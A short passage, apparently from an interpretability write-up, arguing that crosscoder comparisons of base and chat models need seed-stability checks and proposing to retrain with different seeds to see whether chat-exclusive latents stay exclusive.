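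Seed stability may be the gap in the table that matters most for comparisons. Lindsey and colleagues preferred one crosscoder to matching separate SAEs partly because SAE training is random, but crosscoder training also starts from random weights. If a latent looks exclusive to the chat model in one run and shared in the next, it is poor evidence about what fine-tuning added. Researchers could test this by training the same crosscoder twice with different seeds and counting how many exclusive latents stay exclusive.
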